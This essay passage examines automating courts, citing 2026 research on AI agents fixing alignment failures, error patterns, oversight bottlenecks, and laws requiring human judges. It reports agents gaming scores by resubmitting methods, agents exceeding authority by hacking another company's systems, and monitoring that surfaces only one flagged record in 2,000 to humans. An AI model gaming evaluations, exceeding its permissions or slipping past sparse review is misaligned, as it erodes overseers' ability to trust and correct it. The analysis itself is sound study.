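In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents can repair trained models. They chose ten known failures, several of which would matter in a court, such as making claims a source does not support, agreeing with a user's false belief, and treating people differently because of their demographic group. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research, proposed a training method, trained a small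 model for about half an hour and received a score. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours.

The score measures how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closes:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that improves from 60% to 80% on a test has closed half the gap to a perfect score. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. Agents could not win by fixing one test and neglecting the others, because a method that closes half the gap on two tests and leaves a third test unchanged scores zero. An ordinary average would give it 33%.

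For all ten failures, the agents' leading method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced safety researchers offered ideas, and the best AI method beat the best human one on all seven. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

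The researchers then asked a weaker model to correct a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8. The result scored 65% on an audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full training. In this test, the researchers required Sonnet 5 to work on all ten failures together, because fixing one can worsen another. For the same reason, anyone who retrains a model has to measure everything again, whereas a programmer can correct the age limit in a benefits program and leave the rest alone.

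These results are good news for courts wherever somebody can write a test. A program can check whether a cited case exists, so agents could probably make invented citations much rarer. But agents can't fix a fault that nobody has noticed, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and a bad test, such as the imaginary ministry's count of successful appeals, would lead them to make the wrong changes.

The same model did far worse on work that couldn't be scored automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days for each and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors graded the results as they would a conference submission, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

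The agents managed the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, which most of the experts surveyed beforehand had not expected. But the agents' judgment was poor. They began with reasonable ideas, similar to the original authors', then abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

While the agents worked, AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but kept the same approach. In a court system built this way, faults could be recorded and left unrepaired, much as Robodebt continued after numerous tribunal rulings against it.

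Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had done the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with an OpenAI model, which failed in similar ways. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the result applies to the agents of mid-2026 and may not hold for newer ones.

If machines do the building, they might also add errors that people find harder to see than human ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) makes this argument about AI systems that research the safety of other AI systems. Developers train models partly on human approval, which removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems can also make mistakes unlike human ones. For example, an agent that writes a test for secret plotting might put "scheming" in the file's name, which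 would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer would be unlikely to look for it.

Bowkis and colleagues also warn that work by copies of one model will share faults. Suppose a ministry receives ten favourable reports on its court software, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if the reports are independent, but 10% if they all rest on the same assumption and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false. An official reading the reports may be unable to tell which is the case. No experiment backs this argument, but the shared faults in the students' radar programs make it plausible.

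### Scattered errors and consistent ones

Whether errors protect people from machine rule depends on their pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the errors of AI models into a consistent part, called bias, and a scattered part, called variance. Bias here is a statistical term and need not involve prejudice. It is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers spread around their own average, and

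error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right sentence in a case is 24 months, and a court runs the same file through its software many times. Three programs might behave as follows.

| Program | Sentences, in months | Bias² | Variance | Error | Scattered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 or 30, equally often | 0 | 36 | 36 | 100% |
| B | Always 30 | 36 | 0 | 36 | 0% |
| C | 24 or 36, equally often | 36 | 36 | 72 | 50% |

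A and B are equally inaccurate, but A's error is much easier to reduce and to detect. If the court runs A nine times and averages the sentences, the variance falls to 36/9 = 4, and the typical error shrinks from six months to two. Averaging nine runs of B leaves its error at six months. A clerk can discover A's fault by submitting the same file a few times, without knowing the right sentence, but nobody can discover B's fault without knowing that 30 months is too long.

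Hägele and colleagues put each question to each model at least 30 times. They tested models from 2025, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, mainly on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the scattered share of its error became. In one family of models, the larger versions made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were less scattered on easy questions but tended to be more scattered on the hardest ones, though that last trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

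Software with scattered errors might order the demolition of the wrong house on one run in a thousand, with no way to predict which. A single bad ruling like this is enough to cause an accident, but to keep power over people, a court would have to err in the same direction again and again. Suppose humans brought 20 separate challenges to the machines' authority and needed to win only one. If the software decided each challenge by coin toss, the machines would win all 20 about once in a million attempts. If it were firmly biased towards upholding automated decisions, they would win all 20 every time.

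This is the strongest support for the reply about human error, because scattered mistakes do make organised domination less likely. But the example assumes that officials would obey the one ruling that went against the machines. A bias in the machines' favour can arise without any plan or intent, as with the court that heard challenges to its own automation.

But courts have good reason to get rid of scattered errors. Litigants expect like cases to end alike, and a program that sentenced similar defendants to 18 months on Monday and 30 on Tuesday would cause a scandal. The obvious remedy is to run each case several times and take the average or majority result. This is easy and makes the court fairer, but it leaves the consistent errors in place and removes the scattered ones that would have kept them from adding up.

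Better models may have the same effect. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers and believe that the goals in them were well specified. They worry that where a goal is badly specified, the resulting bias will come to dominate as models improve and their other errors shrink. This could happen in courts, because nobody can define a correct judgment precisely. AI can also exceed its authority while it still makes mistakes. Developers disclosed in 2026 that fallible agents had done so, and Ghaffary reports that in OpenAI's case this meant hacking another company's systems.

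### If people only set goals and approve results

Suppose the handover continues until a ministry only states what it wants from its court software, AI systems build it, and officials approve the result. Such systems would still always contain mistakes, because a model that learns from limited data will make errors whoever trains it. The remaining human mistakes would be in the goal, and a mistake in the goal pushes every case in the same direction. Norbert Wiener feared this kind of mistake most, and it gives people the least protection.

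Approval could still catch a bad goal if officials saw enough of the results. Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at the company, because Claude writes code faster than people can read it. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. One automated system flags roughly 100,000 records of their activity a week for more automated review, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a human. They may well be the right 50, since most of the flagged records are probably harmless. But software selects them, so people are unlikely to see an error that the software cannot recognise.

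An official in charge of an automated court would be in a similar position. Suppose the current software has built its own replacement, which scores 99.2% on the ministry's tests, up from 98.9%. As long as she can refuse to install it, humans have not lost control. But to refuse for a good reason, she needs to know whether the tests measure justice or only agreement with the software's earlier rulings. If a few judges still decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's answers, she can compare the new version's rulings with theirs. If the old software also wrote the tests and supplied the answers, the extra 0.3 points may mean only that the new version agrees with it more often.

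## Whether rules requiring a human judge could stop or reverse the delegation

A legislature could try to keep people in charge with a one-sentence law reserving every judicial decision to a human. Several countries already have similar rules. These rules will last only if people still see a reason for them once software outperforms most judges, and they will work only if someone can tell when a judge has broken them.

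### Reasons for keeping a human judge

The most ambitious argument is that a machine cannot judge at all, however good its rulings look. Legal scholars who take this view often borrow the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and behaving in accordance with it. A lift that stays put when overloaded behaves in accordance with the safety rules, but it does not follow them because it does not know they exist. These scholars argue that a language model can likewise produce the text of a judgment without understanding what eviction means to a tenant, or why an honest witness might hesitate. In their view, more computing power would not help, because that understanding comes from living among other people.

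Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, took nearly the opposite position in 2019. He proposed judging a machine's legal opinions by whether they persuade, whatever goes on inside the machine. Even if Volokh is wrong, and the argument from understanding may show that a machine's ruling is not a judgment in the present sense of the word, a tenant who receives an eviction order still has to leave. A legislature can also redefine the judge's job to suit the software.

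In *The fully automated court decision is an illusion*, Nink starts from the failings of human judges. In German criminal trials, for example, the prosecutor proposes a sentence before the defence speaks, which can pull the judge towards that sentence. To reduce such errors, Nink would let software suggest a sentence based on comparable cases, but he rules out letting a machine decide. He argues that a machine lacks a basic understanding of the real world, can be overwhelmed by unforeseen cases, and cannot take personal responsibility. Nink was writing around the time of the Covid-19 pandemic, and language models have since made the claim about unforeseen cases less convincing. The argument about responsibility has held up better, but it is a reason not to automate the courts and doesn't show that automating them is impossible.

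Morison and Harkens (2019) see judging as an essentially social activity and doubt that algorithms could ever fully reproduce it. When two neighbours go to court over a fence, they are partly arguing about what neighbours owe each other, and the ruling helps to settle that as well as where the fence goes. This describes courts well, but social practices change. Borrowers once expected a bank manager to decide on their loan, and most now accept a credit score. If litigants came to accept machine rulings in the same way, the social character of judging would no longer be an argument against machine judges.

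The dignity of judges is another reason to require a human judge. Chief Justice John Roberts warned in 2023 that AI risks "dehumanizing the law" (Browning 2025, *The Dawn of the "AI Judge"?*). Tamez and Symons (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, try to say what would be lost. They focus on the standing that comes with an office, rather than the dignity that every human being has, which no technology can reduce. A stranger who spits near an appeal judge's feet without knowing who she is insults her as a person but does not affect her standing as a judge. That standing depends largely on her role in checking claims and giving reasons, so a judge who passes on the output of an opaque program has less claim to it.

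But Tamez and Symons also accept that it can be good for some social roles to lose dignity, so they need to show that the judge's standing is worth protecting. They argue that respected courts depend on it. A more practical reason is that if the office loses its standing, good lawyers will stop applying, and a country that wants its human judges back will struggle to recruit them.

All of these arguments depend on something that machines lack or that people still value, so they may lose force as the software improves and the public gets used to it. A more durable reason to keep human judges is that nobody can be sure in advance that the software will stay good, even if it makes fewer mistakes than any judge, and human judges make it possible to change course. But a ministry with a long backlog will want to know how likely a disaster is before it pays for this safeguard.

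### What the laws forbid

The European Union's AI Act does not ban machine judges, but it classes as high-risk software that helps a court research facts and law or apply the law to the facts. Makers of high-risk systems have duties on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Recital 61, part of the Act's preamble, states that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity", but a recital only guides the reading of the articles and creates no duty of its own.

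Some court software can avoid the high-risk class if it doesn't materially influence the outcome. CCBE (2025), which represents Europe's bar associations, lists the four kinds that may qualify:

- software for a narrow procedural task
- software that improves work a human has already completed
- software that detects departures from past patterns of decision, so long as it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review
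- software for a task that prepares the ground for an assessment.

China's "abnormal judgment warnings" resemble the third kind, but they would probably fail the test when they reach the judge before she rules and pressure her to change her mind. A bail score cannot qualify for any of the exemptions, because the Act always treats software that profiles people in these fields as high-risk.

According to the European Commission's help desk for the Act, a supplier cannot avoid these rules by calling one module of a system harmless and asking for an exemption, because the class depends on what the modules do together. Its example is a system that searches past decisions and also suggests passages for the final ruling. However, the duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2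 December 2027 as the new date for this class, instead of August 2026. Courts therefore have sixteen more months to install such tools and come to depend on them.

Other rules come closer to requiring a human judge.

| Rule | What it forbids | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| German constitution, as Nink reads it | A final judicial decision by anything but a human judge | Suggestions that do not bind the judge |
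| Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Decisions with legal effects based solely on automated processing | Cases where the person consents, a contract requires it, or a statute allows it with safeguards |
| French data protection law | Court decisions about a person's behaviour that rest on automated profiling of their personality | Software that does no such profiling |
| China's 2022 opinion on AI in courts | Replacing judges with AI, however far the technology develops | AI output as a reference for the judge |
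| Virginia's 2025 law on AI in criminal justice | Decisions from bail to parole without a human decision-maker | Civil cases, and recommendations to the human |

Article 22 would not stop a parliament that wanted automated courts, because the parliament would have to pass a statute anyway and could write the safeguards into it. The French rule is stricter in one respect, since it also covers a judge who signs a decision based on automated profiling. But it would not cover a program that decided a dispute over an unpaid invoice. Virginia's law also leaves out civil disputes, and small debts are the obvious place to start automating. The American Judicature Society (2026) describes AI governance in the United States as fragmented and finds gaps in what courts know about their own exposure to AI.

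Germany's rule is the hardest to remove. Amending the constitution takes a two-thirds majority in both houses of parliament, and no amendment can change its guarantee of human dignity. If the Constitutional Court ruled that this guarantee requires a human judge, no amendment could replace human judges with machines. The protection would then depend on who sits on that court, which is a good reason to automate the court last, if at all.

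### What counts as a human decision

Most of these rules require someone to distinguish a human decision from a machine's. An American case from August 2026 shows that a judge may need to give a ruling little thought before the law treats it as hers. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, T. Matthew Phillips sued Mari Parlade, a Nevada state judge who had ruled on motions in his family court case, alleging that she had relied wholly on AI "without any discretionary human thought". American judges are immune from civil claims over their judicial acts, even malicious ones, so Phillips argued that a ruling without human thought was not a judicial act, and that by delegating the whole decision she had acted without any jurisdiction.

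The federal judge, Gloria Navarro, rejected both arguments. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial Immunity, Court Rules* (2026) reprints her reasoning. Courts consider whether the act is a normal judicial function, whether it took place in the judge's chambers, whether the dispute centred on a case before the judge, and whether it arose from dealing with the judge in her official capacity. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, and the dispute was about Phillips's own case. He had not alleged that anything happened outside chambers, and he cited no authority for his claim about jurisdiction. Navarro dismissed the case with prejudice, so he cannot bring it again.

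Navarro did not find that Parlade had used AI, and Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made by AI*, points out that no fact in the decision supports the allegation. Navarro also did not approve of judges handing over their decisions. Immunity exists because a judge who feared a lawsuit from every loser could not rule freely. But the test for immunity depends only on the outward form of the act, which is the same whether or not anyone has thought about the ruling.

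Another federal court had dealt with a similar question in May, in a case about officials. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how two staff members from the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body, gave ChatGPT the descriptions of hundreds of humanities grants and asked whether each one related at all to "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The chatbot flagged a whaling museum that wanted to create an "inclusive" experience. The staff adopted its answers wholesale and used them to cancel more than 1,400 grants. The government claimed that ChatGPT had merely provided context. The court rejected this because the staff had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. It ruled the cancellations unconstitutional.

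It is right for accountability that a person who adopts a machine's answer without thinking counts as having made a decision, since officials should not be able to blame a chatbot. But this is less helpful to anyone who wants a law to guarantee human judges. By the same reasoning, a judge who signs drafts unread has made a decision, so she has complied with a law that requires only a human decision-maker. Morison and Harkens had already warned that semi-automated justice can seem to avoid the known dangers of full automation while many of them remain.

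European law has begun to consider whether the person who signs a decision actually made it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the credit scores that a German agency, SCHUFA, sells to banks. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. The same reasoning could cover a recommended judgment that judges nearly always adopt. Nink would also forbid what he calls a "takeover automatism", in which the suggestion becomes the decision by default. Applying either test would require someone to find out how judges actually use the recommendations.

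### Who would notice, and what a litigant could do

Outsiders have little access to that information. Data protection authorities enforce Article 22 against companies and ministries, but the GDPR gives them no power over courts acting in their judicial capacity. Surveys provide little of it either. Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, reports that more than 60% of American federal judges have used AI in their work at least once. But a survey of 135 judges in San Diego County drew replies from only 10 to 12%, or about 15 people, and most did not want to discuss the subject.

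Higher courts can act when an unread order contains a visible mistake. Saxena reports that in March 2026 a California appeal court reprimanded a trial judge who had signed an order without checking the citations the parties had submitted. At the conference Saxena was covering, a San Diego judge said the case put judges on notice that they could be disciplined for signing AI-generated work without checking it. Anyone with a law library can prove that a cited case does not exist. But if a draft cites real cases and reaches a plausible result, nobody can tell from the page how long the judge spent on it. Better software will therefore make breaches of a rule requiring a human judge harder to detect.

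Reason says a litigant who suspects a breach can appeal, petition a higher court for an order, or complain to the body that disciplines judges. But an appeal mainly tests whether the ruling is right, so a correct ruling that no human read would probably stand. The other two options need evidence about how the judge worked, which the judge and the court hold. The humanities grants case turned out differently partly because the questions to ChatGPT and its answers came out in the litigation.

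Courts can also require reasons, whoever or whatever makes the decision. Katyal's *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* describes a severely disabled woman in West Virginia whose yearly Medicaid funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began to use a secret formula. The cut would have forced her to leave her family home. A court ruled in her favour because the contractor had given no "ascertainable standards" and no explanation specific to her. This remedy worked well against a formula that produced only a number, but it would be much easier to satisfy the same requirement today because a language model can write every claimant an individual explanation in seconds, true or not. Katyal argues more broadly that judges should protect minorities from biased software as they protect them from hostile majorities, which assumes that the software is not also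 making the judges' decisions.

### What going back would take

Suppose a country has automated its courts and wants to return to human judges. Passing a new statute would be the easy part. The country would also need people who can judge, laws they can apply without a machine, and a way to run a courtroom while the automated system is off. Without these, parliament could repeal the automation and have to restore it within days.

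Judges take the longest to replace, because new ones learn largely from experienced ones. If a human judge can decide 750 cases a year, a court system with a million cases a year would need about 1,333 judges to work without software. Suppose the system keeps a fixed share of cases for judges who work without AI, and each of these judges can train one newcomer in two years. The number of judges then doubles every two years.

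| Share of cases decided without AI | Judges in practice | Years to rebuild a fully human court |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 667 | 2 |
| 20% | 267 | 6 |
| 5% | 67 | 10 |
| 1% | 13 | 14 |
| None | 0 | No one left to train them |

The figures are invented and optimistic, since they ignore retirements and the time that training takes away from cases. But they show that even a small reserve is far better than none, and how much harder it becomes to reverse the delegation as people leave the courts. A government with a reserve of 1% would need fourteen years, longer than most governments last, and its successors would have to keep funding a project whose results they might never see.

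Keeping the law readable is easier than making it readable again. If judges in the reserve regularly apply new statutes without a machine, parliament will soon hear about any that they cannot understand. Lawmakers then have to do without some very detailed rules, including a few that would be fairer than simple ones. A court also needs forms, case files and a hearing list that work when the main system does not. It can test these by switching the software off for one week a year. In the example, about 19,000 cases fall due in a week and 67 judges could decide fewer than 1,000 of them. Some 18,000 people would wait longer for a ruling, which is a small drawback if the test reveals that the backup forms no longer match the law.

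Parliament must also remain able to repeal the system. The statute itself threatens this less than the commitments that build up around it, such as a twenty-year contract or a constitutional right to a decision within days. A country could sensibly put the guarantee of a human judge in the constitution and the permission for software only in ordinary law, so that automated judges would be easier to abolish than human ones. However, a supplier that can lose its contract at any election will charge more.

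### Measures that would keep the brake strong

A quota of cases decided without AI would do the most to stop or reverse the delegation. The court should draw the cases by lot, so that judges get hard ones as well as easy ones and officials can compare their rulings with the software's. The comparison alone would take only three judges, who could decide 2,000 cases in a year. If judges and software disagree in 5% of cases, a sample of that size measures the rate to within about one percentage point. A 5% quota would take 67 judges, and the court needs the other 64 so that it can rebuild a human judiciary. Their rulings would also add human decisions to the training data, but engineers would have to give them extra weight, because in the policing model outside information with a weight of 5% corrected only part of the runaway effect.

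Reserving a quota of cases for human judges means paying their salaries, and it also harms some litigants. If judges get 2% of cases wrong and the software gets 1% wrong, a quota of 50,000 cases a year adds 500 wrong decisions, which fall on people chosen by lot. Everyone in the quota also waits longer. A government could let people opt out, but then the remaining cases would no longer be a fair sample.

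A right of appeal to a human protects the litigant directly, but the number of judges it requires depends on how many people use it. If 4% of losing parties appeal and each appeal takes as long as two ordinary cases, the example court needs another 107 judges. If 20% appeal, it needs 533, which removes much of the saving. A fee would reduce the number of appeals, but mostly by deterring the poor. The appeal judge must also work from the original file instead of the machine's summary.

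Together, the 5% quota and the lower rate of appeals would require about 174 judges, or 13% of the full number. If the appeals were complete rehearings, the judges hearing them would also stay in practice, and rebuilding would take six years instead of ten. On these assumptions, a government could keep most of the savings from automation and still undo it later.

Several other measures cost less money but have drawbacks of their own:

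- An expiry date, after which the permission for automated decisions lapses unless parliament renews it. Those who want to continue would have to win a vote, instead of those who want to stop. But parliament will renew anything the courts cannot work without, so the date has little force unless there is also a reserve of judges.
- Records of how long a judge had the file open and what she changed in the draft. These would give litigants the evidence they now lack. They would also let a court president watch every judge at work, which is how software became a means of control in China. A court could reduce this danger by storing the records with an independent body that releases them only on appeal.
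- A duty to tell the parties whenever software drafts any part of a ruling. More of them would then appeal, including many with no real grounds.
- The human panel for disputes about the machines. Its judges would need some ordinary cases as well, and whoever appoints them gains a good deal of power.

A government under pressure from a backlog would be tempted to cut the quota first, because its benefits are invisible while the software works. A cut from 5% to 4% looks small. It saves 13 salaries and spares 10,000 people a longer wait, and by the table's figures the time needed to rebuild stays at ten years, though after four such cuts it rises to fourteen. A legislature could guard against this by writing the quota into the constitution, or by requiring ministers to publish how many years a return to human judges would take after each proposed cut.
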